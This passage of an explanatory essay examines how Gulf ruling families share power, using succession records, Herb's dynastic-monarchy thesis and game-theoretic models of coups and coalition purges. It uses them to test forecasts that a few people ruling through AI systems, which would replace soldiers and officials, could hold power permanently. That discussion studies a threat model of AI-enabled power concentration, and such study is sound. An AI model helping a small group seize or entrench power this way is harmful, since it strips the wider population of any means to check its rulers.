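# Ruling families of the Gulf: can a small elite share power for long?

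## The Gulf monarchies and the question they are used to answer

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the six hereditary monarchies on the Arab side of the Persian Gulf. Their rulers all hold real political power. *Resilient Royals* (Yom and Gause, 2012) describes Arab kings and emirs who appoint cabinets, dictate the main lines of policy, control the army and police, and leave parliaments and courts only limited authority.

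The families behind these rulers have held power for generations, but individual rulers have often been less secure. Qatar has had four emirs since independence in 1971: relatives overthrew two, a third stepped down, and the fourth reigns now. Brown (2017) lists similar cases in nearby monarchies in *All in the Family*, a commentary on Gulf successions. The Saudi family deposed one king, and a nephew assassinated another. Oman's sultan overthrew his own father. In Kuwait in 2006, a new emir lost his position almost immediately because he was too ill to rule. Yet by Brown's count, Yemen's is the only monarchy to have disappeared from the peninsula.

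*Family survival* means that the same family still rules. *Ruler survival* means that a monarch keeps the throne until he dies or freely steps down. In Qatar the Al Thani family has ruled without a break, but of the three emirs whose reigns have ended, only Hamad bin Khalifa survived as a ruler. He handed the throne to his son in 2013, though it can be hard to judge from outside a palace whether a ruler steps down freely. Qatar can therefore be both a model of stable family rule and a warning to autocrats with ambitious relatives.

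Replacing an heir fits neither category. King Salman of Saudi Arabia replaced his crown prince in 2015 and again in 2017, but he remained king and his family continued to rule.

### The six states

| State | Ruling family and start of its rule | Ruler, November 2026 | Heir | Formal succession rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Al Saud; present kingdom from 1932 | King Salman | Mohammed bin Salman, his son | King names a descendant of the founder after consulting a family council; under a 2017 amendment, later kings must choose from another branch |
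| Kuwait | Al Sabah; mid-18th century | Emir Mishal al-Ahmad | Sabah Khaled al-Hamad | Emir nominates a descendant of Mubarak (ruled 1896–1915); parliament must approve |
| Qatar | Al Thani; mid-19th century | Emir Tamim bin Hamad | None named as of 2025 | Emir chooses among his sons |
| Bahrain | Al Khalifa; 1783 | King Hamad bin Isa | Salman bin Hamad, his eldest son | Eldest son, unless the king picks another son |
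| Oman | Al Busaid; 1744 | Sultan Haitham bin Tariq | Theyazin bin Haitham, his eldest son | Eldest son, since 2021 |
| UAE | Seven families, among them Al Nahyan (Abu Dhabi, 1793) and Al Maktoum (Dubai, 1833) | President Mohamed bin Zayed, ruler of Abu Dhabi | None for the presidency; in Abu Dhabi, his son Khaled bin Mohamed | The seven rulers elect one of themselves president for five years |

The last column mostly follows *Transitioning Power* (Grabowski, Hartliński and Czulda, 2026), which compares the succession laws of all six states. Oman now bases its National Day on the starting date given here, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid congratulates Sultan Haitham and the Omani people*. The dates for Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain are the conventional ones, and those for Kuwait and Qatar are approximate. The heir in Oman took his title in 2021, and the heir in Abu Dhabi took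 his in 2023.

The formal rules are an imperfect guide to practice. Kuwait's requirement of parliamentary approval is the strongest outside check in the table, but in 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution, as at least one earlier emir had done.

The starting dates also make the record look longer than it is. Yom and Gause argue that families such as the Al Khalifa and the Al Sabah could not impose their will on rival tribes until Britain formalised their claims in defence treaties in the late nineteenth century. There were also few ministries to divide among relatives before oil paid for a modern state. The record that is useful for studying how a ruling group shares power therefore covers decades rather than two or three centuries.

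Not every member of a ruling family is eligible for the throne. Qatar's constitution limits the succession to descendants of Hamad bin Khalifa, who became emir only in 1995. The Al Thani could rule for another century while most of the family remained ineligible for the throne. How well a ruling family has survived therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the family.

Unlike the other Gulf monarchies, the UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, where each has one vote. A decision needs five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. By custom the council makes the ruler of Abu Dhabi president and the ruler of Dubai vice president and prime minister. Grabowski and colleagues think the council approves what the leading families have already settled. The custom has since shifted slightly in Abu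 Dhabi's favour. WAM's *UAE President, VPs congratulate Emir of Kuwait on successful medical examinations* (2026), a notice from the state news agency, lists a second vice president, Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother.

The UAE has one bargain between its ruling families and, within each emirate, a separate one among relatives. Peace between Abu Dhabi and Dubai is therefore not evidence that the brothers and cousins in either ruling family are at peace with each other.

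### Ruling through relatives and ruling through outsiders

The political scientist Michael Herb gave the Gulf system of rule its usual name, *dynastic monarchy*. In his 1999 book, *All in the Family*, he argued that oil money alone does not explain Gulf politics and put the ruling families at the centre of his explanation. McDuffee's review of the book, also titled *All in the Family*, quotes his definition of a dynastic monarchy as one in which the ruling family becomes an institution of government by "monopolizing the key offices of the state". The family holds the state collectively, and the monarch is its senior member.

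Members of the Gulf's ruling families still hold many of the top government posts. In Kuwait, the crown prince, the prime minister and the ministers of interior, defence and foreign affairs are all Al Sabah, according to Kuwait News' *سمو أمير البلاد يستقبل سمو ولي العهد وسمو رئيس مجلس الوزراء* (2026), a report of the emir's audiences on 16 November. Qatar's prime minister, who is also foreign minister, and its interior minister are both Al Thani. Both accompanied the emir to Germany the same month, according to Qatar Day's *HH the Amir Meets North Rhine-Westphalia Minister-President in Germany* (2026). In the UAE, Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser, according to WAM's *Emir of Qatar receives Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2026). Bahrain's crown prince is also prime minister, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed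 receives Crown Prince of Bahrain* (2026).

The kings of Jordan and Morocco also hold near-absolute power, but they govern through politicians and officers who are not royal, and they seek support well outside the palace. Yom and Gause write that from the 1960s the Moroccan monarchy used payments, policy guarantees and nationalist appeals to win over businessmen, large landowners and religious authorities. Jordan's kings expanded the public sector and brought tribal communities and the Christian minority into the state. As McDuffee summarises Herb, a king in this type of monarchy manoeuvres among the army, the parliament and the parties, and the monarchy falls when he loses his balance.

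The difference shows up when crowds demand concessions, because a king can dismiss a minister from outside his family more easily than a relative with his own following in it. In 2011 the kings of Morocco and Jordan could offer new cabinets and constitutional amendments. Bahrain's opposition also asked King Hamad for a new cabinet, but Yom and Gause report that his prime minister and his military chief, both relatives, rejected such concessions. Yom and Gause describe a similar problem in Kuwait, where appointing a commoner as prime minister would have satisfied many democratic activists, but the emir could not overcome his family's opposition.

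Herb placed all six Gulf states in the dynastic group, and none of their monarchies has fallen. He put Jordan, Morocco, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Iran and Afghanistan in the other group, and the last five of those monarchies fell between 1952 and 1979. This striking contrast explains much of the interest in the Gulf families. But the comparison covers only thirteen cases, which differ in many ways besides family rule, and the monarchies of Jordan and Morocco have survived without it.

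### Sharing power, or only appearing to

A cabinet can be full of princes under either power-sharing or personal rule. *Power-sharing* here means an arrangement in which several members of a ruling group each hold offices, forces or income that the leader cannot easily take back. Under *personal rule*, one leader can appoint, dismiss and punish the other members of the elite at will. If a king gives the defence ministry to his cousin but can easily remove him the next week, he has not shared power with him.

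This matters most at present in Saudi Arabia. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reports that a royal decree in August 2026 renewed the cabinet for another four-year term, with the crown prince as prime minister and every minister still in place. Ministers may keep their jobs because they are too strong to dismiss or because they have given no offence. To tell which, one has to look at what happened when a ruler tried to remove somebody. King Salman replaced two crown princes within about two years, which is better evidence than the cabinet list and points towards personal rule.

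In a *palace coup*, members of a ruler's own family or court remove him, but the monarchy survives. Oman had a clear example in 1970, when Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father with British help. He then reigned for fifty years as sultan of the same dynasty. The 1958 coup in Iraq was not a palace coup because it ended the monarchy. Kuwait in 2006 is hard to classify because the National Assembly voted to remove the ailing emir, but his successor was another Al Sabah.

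A palace coup always counts against ruler survival, but its implications for power-sharing are less obvious. It may mean that the sharing broke down, or that the relatives had enough power of their own to remove a ruler who had stopped sharing.

### What the Gulf is supposed to prove

People who bring up the Gulf families in arguments about oligarchy tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

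1. **Small groups can share power for a long time.** This is a claim about what has happened. Family survival does not establish it, because a family can survive under one relative who has taken everything. It takes evidence that several members held things the ruler could not take back, and that they did so for decades.

2. **Identifiable institutions make this possible.** This is a claim about causes. Brown, setting out Herb's argument, names two candidates: relatives fill so many senior posts that much of the leadership has a stake in the system, and an open-ended succession lets a prince who loses today hope to come back later. The rival explanations are oil, foreign protection and luck. Bahrain shows why they are hard to dismiss. Its family filled the key offices in 2011, and the monarchy still needed about 1,500 soldiers and police from its neighbours, led by Saudi Arabia, before it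 launched its full crackdown on the uprising.

3. **The same would hold for a few people who ruled through AI.** This is an inference from one kind of group to another, and it can fail even if the Gulf families did share power and their institutions were the reason.

The term "small" also needs defining. The ruling families are large, but far fewer people have a formal say. The UAE's Federal Supreme Council has seven members. Saudi Arabia's Allegiance Council, the family body that the king consults about his heir, had 34 members in 2024, by Grabowski and colleagues' count: three surviving sons of the founder, thirty grandsons and one great-grandson. These bodies are close enough in size to a company board or a party politburo to make the comparison worthwhile.

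According to some forecasts, advanced AI could let a handful of people rule more or less permanently. Rulers have so far needed large numbers of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. In an *AI-based oligarchy*, a hypothetical regime, AI systems would do that work, and the population would lose its main way of bringing the rulers down. But this only deals with threats from outside the group. A forecast that the oligarchy will last must also assume that the group does not split, with one member or faction using the same systems to expel the rest. The Gulf families are a useful comparison because their members have often fallen out over the generations without the family losing the state. It also matters whether a forecast is about the survival of the oligarchy or of its members' hold on power, since an oligarchy could last a very long time while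 its members removed one another.

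## Why small ruling groups tend to shrink to one person

When a ruling group loses a member, the rest usually have more to divide. A ruler who takes the defence ministry from his cousin gains its budget and its soldiers. Even if the ruler sincerely promised never to do this, the cousin has to consider what he will want once he is strong enough to act. This is the *commitment problem*: others do not believe a ruler's promise to share power, because he will later be able to break it and will gain by doing so.

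Democratic politicians face similar temptations, but they are also subject to independent courts. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), a review of the mathematical work on dictatorship, treats this as the essential difference between democracies and dictatorships. If no authority stands above a ruler, only the people he made a promise to can punish him for breaking it.

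Written rules seem to give those people little protection. According to Svolik's count, reported in the review, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. The military took part in almost half, and about a third involved overt violence. These figures do not measure how often a ruling family or party fell with its leader.

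### A ruler who takes power in small steps

Milan Svolik, a political scientist and co-author of that review, modelled the problem as a game in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) and developed the argument in his 2012 book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. In the game, a dictator and his allies share the benefits of ruling. The dictator can keep to the bargain or quietly enlarge his share, for example by giving a regiment to an officer who depends on him. The allies see only imperfect signs of what he has done, and they can either do nothing or stage a coup, which may fail. If he has taken more than his share and they do nothing, he is stronger from then on and harder to remove.

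A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how the payoffs work. Suppose the allies receive 60 out of every 100 of the state's income as long as the ruler keeps his word. If he gets away with a grab, he will go on to take nearly everything and leave them 10. A successful coup brings back the 60 under a new ruler, while a failed one leaves the allies with nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds and *q* the probability, in the allies' eyes, that the ruler is cheating. A coup is worth 60*p* to them, and waiting is worth 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*), so they rebel when

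60*p* > 60 − 50*q*

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Suspicion needed before the allies rebel |
|---|---|
| 80% | above 24% |
| 50% | above 60% |
| 30% | above 84% |
| 15% | no level is high enough |

The bottom row shows what Svolik calls an *established* autocracy. There, a coup is worth 9 to the allies and submission is worth 10, so they stay loyal even when they have proof of the cheating. The other rows are *contested* autocracies, in which the ruler leads but his allies could still remove him. Power-sharing is possible only in a contested autocracy, because an established one is personal rule. The Soviet Union was an established autocracy in Stalin's last years, when his colleagues could not remove him, and a contested one under Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964.

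A ruler can move down this table without a master plan. Each power grab that goes unpunished makes a coup less likely to succeed. The allies then need stronger evidence before they act, which makes the next grab safer. Small steps work better than one big one because the allies may be too weak to respond by the time the signs are clear.

The table also shows that honesty does little to protect a ruler from a coup. If the allies rebel whenever they are 25 per cent sure that he is cheating, three out of four of their coups will be against rulers who have not cheated. A ruler who understands this has a reason to seize more power for his own safety, even if he would not otherwise want it.

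Svolik's theory is meant to explain why dictators' tenures vary so much and why power often becomes more concentrated during them. Some rulers fall early, in the contested stage, when their allies can still organise a coup. Those who get past it become established autocrats and may stay for decades. But the theory is about the survival of rulers, and an established autocrat may be secure and still leave a weak regime behind him, because he has removed everyone else who could run it. Saudi Arabia after 2015 may be a case of a family moving from contested to established autocracy, though the outcome will not be clear while King Salman and his son are both alive.

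Secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if a ruler arrests a general, everyone in the palace will know by the evening. The allies may still do nothing. The numbers above are for allies who act as one person, but in practice each decides separately. All of them would gain from stopping the ruler, but whoever moves first risks his life, so each has a reason to hope that someone else will do it. A large elite may therefore resist less well than a small one.

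A ruler can set his potential opponents against each other. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model of "divide and rule" in which a ruler threatens to take revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to the groups that support him. He can threaten every group at once, so each supports him out of fear of the others, and he keeps the revenue himself. In another model they describe, people tolerate a bad ruler from their own ethnic or sectarian group because they fear that power would pass to a different group. Princes might similarly tolerate a greedy uncle on the throne because they fear that the family would otherwise lose it.

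### What a council can and cannot do

If the allies' trouble is partly that they cannot see what the ruler is doing, regular meetings should help. In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) make this case for parties, legislatures and advisory councils, arguing that they ease both the commitment problem and the problem of monitoring a ruler who governs in secret. These bodies can be quite small. In an earlier working paper, Boix and Svolik (2009) noted that even dictatorships with no party or legislature often keep a ruling council or a politburo.

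In the row of invented numbers where a coup has an even chance of success, the allies need to be 60 per cent sure that the ruler is cheating before they rebel. If a rumour leaves them only 40 per cent sure, they wait, and if the rumour was true he gets away with it. If they instead met him every week in a council to go through the accounts and discuss appointments, they would soon find out whether he had cheated. They would rebel if he had, since a coup is worth 30 to them and submission only 10, and otherwise leave him alone.

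A ruler might accept such a council out of self-interest, because it also protects him against coups that start from false rumours. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, an article on ruling parties, makes the related argument that credible power-sharing benefits a dictator by making him less vulnerable to conspiracies, coups and rebellions. According to the article, this works only if the party really controls who gets political positions and people expect the party to last, since a promise of promotion in ten years is worth little if the party may not exist by then.

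In the bottom row of the table, the council achieves nothing. The allies learn for certain that the ruler has cheated, but they still don't rebel because they prefer 10 to 9. Boix and Svolik state that, in general, power-sharing succeeds only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. A council can therefore keep meeting long after it has stopped restraining the ruler, who may even use it to watch his relatives.

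Counts of institutions can therefore mislead. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in a review of research on power-sharing, chart how often authoritarian regimes have had various institutions since 1945. A ruling party appears in 68 per cent of their observations both during the Cold War and after it, and legislatures are even more common. If these bodies restrained rulers merely by existing, personal rule would be rare.

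Meng's *Accessing the State* sets a stricter test. It argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and reduces the leader's discretion over power and resources. A council that only shares information changes *q* in the table, the allies' estimate of what the ruler is doing. Control of a ministry or an armed force can change *p*, the chance that the allies could remove him. By this test, who holds which post in the Gulf families matters more than how often the families meet.

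But an ally who is armed well enough to punish a ruler for cheating may also be strong enough to overthrow an honest one. Paine calls something like this the "threat-enhancing effect" of power-sharing, and it is why sharing power does not clearly solve the commitment problem in his model. A ruler who fears being overthrown may prefer to give nothing away, even though his allies then cannot trust him. Paine notes that monarchs in China and the Middle East were more successful than some of their contemporaries at keeping land from becoming hereditary property outside the state's control.

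Such caution creates other problems for rulers. Egorov and Sonin's (2026) survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, lists hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence among the common patterns of dictatorship. An army creates the same problem on a larger scale. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that a ruler who needs soldiers to repress the public gives those soldiers the means to demand concessions or remove him.

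### Partners who expel one another

The ruler's allies are in danger from one another as well as from him, because any group of them that is strong enough could throw out the others and divide what they had. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2008 as "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies".

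In this game, each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power. A subgroup can expel everyone else if it holds more than half of the group's total power. Expelled members never return. Once the expulsions stop, the survivors divide a pie in proportion to their power, and each wants as large a slice as possible. Members who carry out one expulsion cannot make a binding promise not to carry out another.

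Members of a ruling group get larger shares when they expel others, but the fear of being expelled next deters them. A group is a *self-enforcing coalition* if every subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself be at risk of a further expulsion.

These examples follow those in Gehlbach and colleagues and are small enough to work by hand. A group of two people with unequal power is never stable, because the stronger expels the weaker. If three people, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5, none has more than half of the total of 12, so none can act alone. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker.

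A gets 3/12 of the pie, or 25 per cent. If he helped B to expel C, his share would appear to rise to 3/7, about 43 per cent, but B would then expel him and he would get nothing. A therefore refuses. For the same reason, he refuses to join C against B, and B refuses to join C against A. The three stay together even without a court, a constitution or any affection for one another.

If D, who has power 10, joins the group, the total is 22 and a winning subgroup needs more than 11. D is the strongest member but cannot win alone. He could win with any one of the others, but that partner would refuse because D would expel him next. He could also win with any two of them, but he is stronger than any two combined, so they would refuse for the same reason.

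A, B and C have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel D. They know that the three of them will be stable afterwards, so they expel him, and the most powerful member loses everything. Had D's power been 13, he would have outweighed the other three and ruled alone. Being nearly strong enough to rule alone is therefore dangerous in this game, and a rising prince may have good reason to build power quickly.

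Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin suggested that the example resembles the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, when the other leaders arrested and then executed Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security apparatus. Gehlbach and colleagues add that if Stalin is given a power of 20, the group of five with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is stable. Stalin cannot win alone against the others' combined 22, and anyone who joined him would be at his mercy. Beria was therefore safe from the other three while Stalin lived. Stalin's death broke up the arrangement although nobody else's strength had changed.

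The example is a good illustration but weak evidence. Its numbers are stylised, and one can usually find numbers that fit a purge after it has happened.

### Which sizes are stable

The game's stable group sizes can be calculated exactly when members have nearly equal power, meaning that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one. One person is stable. Suppose *m* is the largest stable size found so far. A larger group of up to 2*m* people is unstable, because *m* of them can expel the others and be safe afterwards. This includes a group of exactly 2*m*, because one half will be slightly more powerful than the other and can expel it. In a group of 2*m* + 1, however, *m* people are a minority, and any majority short of the whole group has an unstable size. So 2*m* + 1 is the next stable size.

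Starting from 1, this gives 3, then 7, then 15, then 31. Each number is one less than a power of two.

If the members have exactly equal power, half of a group is no longer enough to expel the other half. A group of 2*m* is then stable, and the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Starting size | Final size, powers nearly equal | Final size, powers exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
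| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |

So the game does not imply that every small group ends in one-man rule. According to the review, stable coalitions can form without any institution or dominant leader, and they can be larger than a bare majority. A stable group tends to shrink when something disturbs it.

Death is the most obvious disturbance. The game doesn't include deaths, but we can work out what would happen if members died and nobody replaced them. After one death, fifteen nearly equal partners become fourteen, and seven of them expel the other seven. A second death leaves six, who become three. A third leaves two, who become one. Three natural deaths and eleven expulsions have then reduced the group from fifteen members to one. Partners who saw this coming might behave differently, but the exercise shows why a ruling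 group needs a reliable way to replace members, which a family can do with its sons.

In Rome's First Triumvirate, for example, Pompey, Caesar and Crassus dominated politics together until Crassus died in 53 BC, and by 49 BC Pompey and Caesar were at war. Acemoglu and colleagues predict that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. They returned to the subject in a 2009 article, "Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?"

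Fear of what comes next can also block peaceful change. In related work that Gehlbach and colleagues summarise, decision-makers choose who will make the decisions in the next period. They may reject a constitution that would give them better policies today because they expect the new decision-makers to replace it with one that is worse for them. A prince may object to a harmless-looking change in the succession rules for the same reason.

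We should not expect these exact numbers to hold in the Gulf. For example, 31 of the 34 princes on the Saudi Allegiance Council are unlikely to expel the other three. The UAE's Federal Supreme Council has seven rulers, which is a stable size in the game, but their power is far from equal. Abu Dhabi has most of the federation's oil. If its ruler is stronger than the other six combined, then under the game's assumptions he should have expelled them long ago. He has not, which is a reason to examine those assumptions more closely.

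### Where a family may differ from the players

In the coalition game, a defeated player loses everything permanently. Relatives often treat each other less harshly, and a deposed emir may keep his life, his fortune and some of his friends.

The example of A, B and C suggests that treating expelled members more gently could make a ruling group less stable. A refuses to join any expulsion because he would be next and would be left with nothing. If every loser received a generous pension, A would have less reason to refuse. If the pension were worth more than his 25 per cent of the pie, he would gladly help to expel anyone.

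The same is true if losers can come back. Suppose A and B expel C, but C keeps his followers. B can no longer turn on A safely, because A could call C back, and together they would have 8 against B's 4. This makes A safer in a pair than he was before, so he has less reason to protect C in the first place.

On this reasoning, a family that treats the losers of its power struggles kindly should have more palace coups, but each coup should do less damage. Qatar's record is consistent with this, since two emirs were deposed and the same family stayed in power. But other explanations also fit. For example, a deposed ruler may be harmless because a foreign government refuses to help him.

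Relatives also have to deal with one another for life, whereas the players in the coalition game divide the pie only once. A long future can make a promise easier to believe. Suppose a ruler could seize 30 this year by cheating his brothers, but would lose 5 in every later year because they stopped cooperating with him. Cheating would leave him worse off if he expected to rule for twenty more years, but better off if he expected to rule for fewer than six.

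Repeated dealings can help relatives share power, but they do not guarantee it, because a king's incentives can change as he ages, even if his relatives have trusted him all his life. An old king may keep to the agreement because he cares about the family's future after his death. But if he cares much more about his son's future than his nephews', his last years are the best time to break it.

Neither model includes an outside authority that can enforce a bargain. In the Gulf, Britain sometimes had enough influence to decide whether a ruler stayed, as in Oman in 1970. A foreign protector could in principle guarantee a family agreement by refusing to recognise anyone who broke it.

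Foreign protection could just as easily destroy a power-sharing arrangement. If a foreign power's support adds 3 to C's power of 5, he has 8 against the 7 that A and B have together, and he no longer needs either of them. Support for the ruler personally therefore pushes the family towards one-man rule, while support for the family as a whole leaves the balance among its members roughly unchanged.

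In the game, the stronger side also always succeeds in expelling the weaker one and loses nothing in the fight. This may be why the game fits the UAE so poorly. A ruler of Abu Dhabi who tried to expel the other six rulers would risk starting a war among his own cities and frightening away investors, and he would gain only emirates that have little oil. Power-sharing can last even when one member is much stronger, if he would gain too little from expelling the others to justify the risk.

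Perhaps the most serious criticism of the coalition game is that it treats each member's power as fixed and known to everyone, and its results depend heavily on both assumptions. If A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 6.9, their coalition is stable, but if C's power is 7.1, he expels the other two. No one could measure a cousin's strength that precisely, since much of it depends on what other people would do in a confrontation. A and B might rely on a balance of power that no longer exists, or C might attack because he overestimates his support.

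Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, drops the assumption that power is fixed. He defines power as the ruler's probability of defeating the opposition in a conflict. Over time, the ruler gets chances to grab more power, up to a limit that depends on circumstances, and the opposition gets chances to fight him. Luo uses this model to try to explain why power-sharing agreements are fragile and always carry some risk of conflict. It is closer to Svolik's model, in which the ruler grows stronger step by step, than to models in which each partner's power stays constant.

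Expelling a member can change the balance of power among those who remain. In the four-person example, A, B and C expel D and live safely together afterwards, but only because D's power disappears with him. A real security chief's armed men would remain after he was expelled. If C took command of them and gained all of D's power, he would have 15 against A and B's combined 7 and could expel them too. A and B might therefore be wiser to keep D unless they could settle in advance who would get his forces, or break those forces up.

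## Dividing offices and money among relatives

A Gulf ruler, unlike the players in the coalition game, can buy off a defeated relative. Since the mid-twentieth century, his best offer has usually been a government post. Herb's *All in the Family* is largely about how that offer became good enough for princes to accept.

### Why losing princes stopped fighting

Before the modern state, a ruler's brothers, uncles and cousins were among the people most likely to kill him. They had followers and could claim the throne themselves. McDuffee quotes Herb's description of these relatives as having "powerful bargaining resources". They could keep a ruler in power, help another man replace him, or attack him themselves. Mubarak Al Sabah, the ancestor of all Kuwait's later emirs, took power in 1896 by killing two half-brothers.

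A prince who accepted defeat in a succession quarrel got little in return, because the ruler of a pearling port had few jobs to give away and depended on merchants for money. Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues (2016), in *Ruling Families and Business Elites in the Gulf Monarchies*, describe how merchants lent to rulers and paid most of the taxes and customs duties that rulers collected. Both rulers and challengers looked for merchant allies in these quarrels, so a disappointed prince had some hope of finding a backer.

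Oil money paid for ministries, police forces, provincial governments and armies, all of which needed people to run them. In *All the Kings’ Sons*, Kristin Diwan of the Arab Gulf States Institute, summarising Herb, writes that rulers began to use state jobs as consolation prizes for rivals and came to see their brothers as useful in government.

A prince could now expect a good living under a rival's rule, but could lose it if a family war let outsiders take the state. Once one contender looked likely to win, the others had reason to join him early, while he still needed them and had posts to give. This is usually called *bandwagoning*. Diwan (2017), in *New Generation Royals and Succession Dynamics in the Gulf States*, thought this pattern still held, since recent rivalries had not led to violent struggles for power.

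Some invented numbers show why more money was not enough by itself. Suppose that a prince who fights for the throne has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and that there is a 40 per cent chance outsiders will take the state if the family goes to war with itself. His chance of becoming ruler is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. He fights if accepting defeat brings him 5 per cent of what the throne is worth, but joins the winner if it brings him 25 per cent.

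A relative passed over for the throne can accept the offices and money the ruler offers him or try to take the throne himself. If the country's income doubles, the throne and the offer both double in value, so his choice stays the same. It changes only when the ruler can give away a larger *share*. That is hard when the state has a single customs house, but a ruler with a dozen ministries can hand over several and still be the ruler.

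The prince also has to believe that he will keep his share. A ministry addresses this commitment problem better than an allowance, which the ruler can stop at any time. A prince who has run a ministry for ten years has hired its officials and chosen its contractors, many of whom would lose out if he were dismissed.

The winner doesn't always give offices to the losers, however. In Kuwait two branches of the family, descended from Mubarak's sons Jaber and Salem, had usually taken turns to rule. When Sabah al-Ahmad of the Jaber branch won the contest of 2006, he made his brother crown prince and his nephew prime minister. Diwan says this completed the sidelining of the Salem branch. Its members made no substantial return to government until December 2020, when they received two ministries, including defence, under the next emir. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a research institute,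 this was the first cabinet since 1998 to include two of them.

Sabah could probably leave the Salem branch out safely because he had already won without it. Herb argues that a prince's reward depends on how much trouble he could cause, so a weakened branch should expect less.

### Kuwait in 1938 and 1939

Kuwait's ruling family began dividing up the state before oil made the country rich. In the 1930s pearling was in decline, and the Depression and a Saudi embargo were hurting trade. A new oil concession promised better times, but the merchants feared the ruling family would keep the income, according to Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States*, a country handbook. The concession also gave the ruler, Ahmad al-Jabir, regular money that did not come from the merchants. Fanack's *Mubarak Al-Sabah and the British Protectorate* explains that they therefore expected to lose influence over him.

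In June 1938 the merchants held elections for a legislative council. The British agent and most of the ruling family supported them at first (Herb 2016, *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*). With all of them against him, Ahmad accepted the council in early July.

The council then tried to take control of the oil revenues. Britain feared for its concessions and went back to supporting the ruler, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*. By December the council had lost most of its influence, and in March 1939 Ahmad dissolved it for good.

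The ruler's relatives had helped him shut down the merchants' council, and in return they took most of the posts in the new administration. Herb writes that members of the family had held very few positions of responsibility before 1938, but after 1939 they held most of them. The council had set up some of the departments they divided among themselves.

The relatives were worth paying because they had just shown that they could side with somebody else. But sharing power within the family meant sharing less of it with outsiders, especially the merchants. Herb calls the outcome a new sort of absolutism, in which the family shut the merchants out of the state and kept even the British at a distance.

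Similar movements in Dubai and Bahrain ended differently. In Bahrain, Britain opposed a council and none was formed. In Dubai, merchants and dissident members of the ruling family ran a council for some months, until the ruler suppressed it and drove several of its leading supporters into exile. So a merchant revolt was not enough to produce family government. In Kuwait, the ruler also needed his relatives' help, and they could demand something in return.

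Kuwait exported no oil until 1946, but the relatives were already dividing departments in 1939, which is hard to explain by oil alone. The departments were small then, with the prospect of becoming much larger. Without the oil that came later, though, they would not have been worth much. McDuffee quotes Herb as saying that dynastic monarchy occurs "in its full-fledged form only in oil-rich countries."

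Herb writes that the other Gulf families followed Kuwait's example. They may well have, since the families knew one another and faced similar problems. But this is hard to prove, because each family also had ambitious princes and a growing oil income, and might have arrived at the same solution without Kuwait.

### Ministries as private domains

The families have guarded the *sovereign ministries* of defence, interior and foreign affairs most closely. They have also kept the premiership. According to *Gulf prime ministers’ roles will ensure the status quo* (2023), the prime ministers of all six states in April 2023 came from the ruling families, and many were also crown princes or held a sovereign ministry.

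The number of princes in a cabinet can change quickly. In Kuwait's first government under Emir Mishal, who took the throne in December 2023, the prime minister and two ministers belonged to the ruling Al Sabah family. Kuwait Politics' *New Government*, a note on a site that tracks Kuwaiti cabinets, adds that only the prime minister was a descendant of Mubarak. By November 2026 the family held the premiership and all three sovereign ministries.

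Saudi Arabia's princes took fewer ministries than ruling families in neighbouring states, but they held the important ones for decades. The political scientist Steffen Hertog describes the effect in *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010). He argues that oil money broke the state up into "vertically divided fiefdoms" that did not coordinate with one another. Officials in such a fiefdom answer to their own minister and have little to do with colleagues at the same level in other fiefdoms.

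Saudi Arabia set up its first modern ministries in the early 1950s, according to Hertog's lecture *Fiefdoms and Bureaucrats* (2005). Senior princes could design the ministries to suit themselves because the money came from abroad and the public put little pressure on the government to spend it in any particular way.

Talal was in charge of communications, which might have been a natural home for aviation. But controlling the air force as well would have given him more authority than his relatives thought he should have, so they gave aviation to the defence ministry, which had gone to Prince Mansour and his full brothers. The ministry became "Defence and Aviation" and supervised civil airports as well as fighter aircraft until 2011, more than fifty years after the quarrel about Talal's rank began.

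While King Saud and his half-brother Crown Prince Faisal competed for control, each built up the institutions he could use, Faisal the Council of Ministers and Saud the royal court. Hertog dates the end of this fluid period to October 1962, when Faisal formed a cabinet with senior princes in the sovereign ministries and commoners in most of the technical ones. The branches of the family that received the sovereign ministries still held them 43 years later, when Hertog gave his lecture.

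The main Saudi ministries stayed with the same groups of brothers for decades, even as kings changed. This is some of the best evidence that the princes really shared power. Kings may still have been able to dismiss them, and King Salman and his son later removed princes from these posts.

### Three armies under different princes

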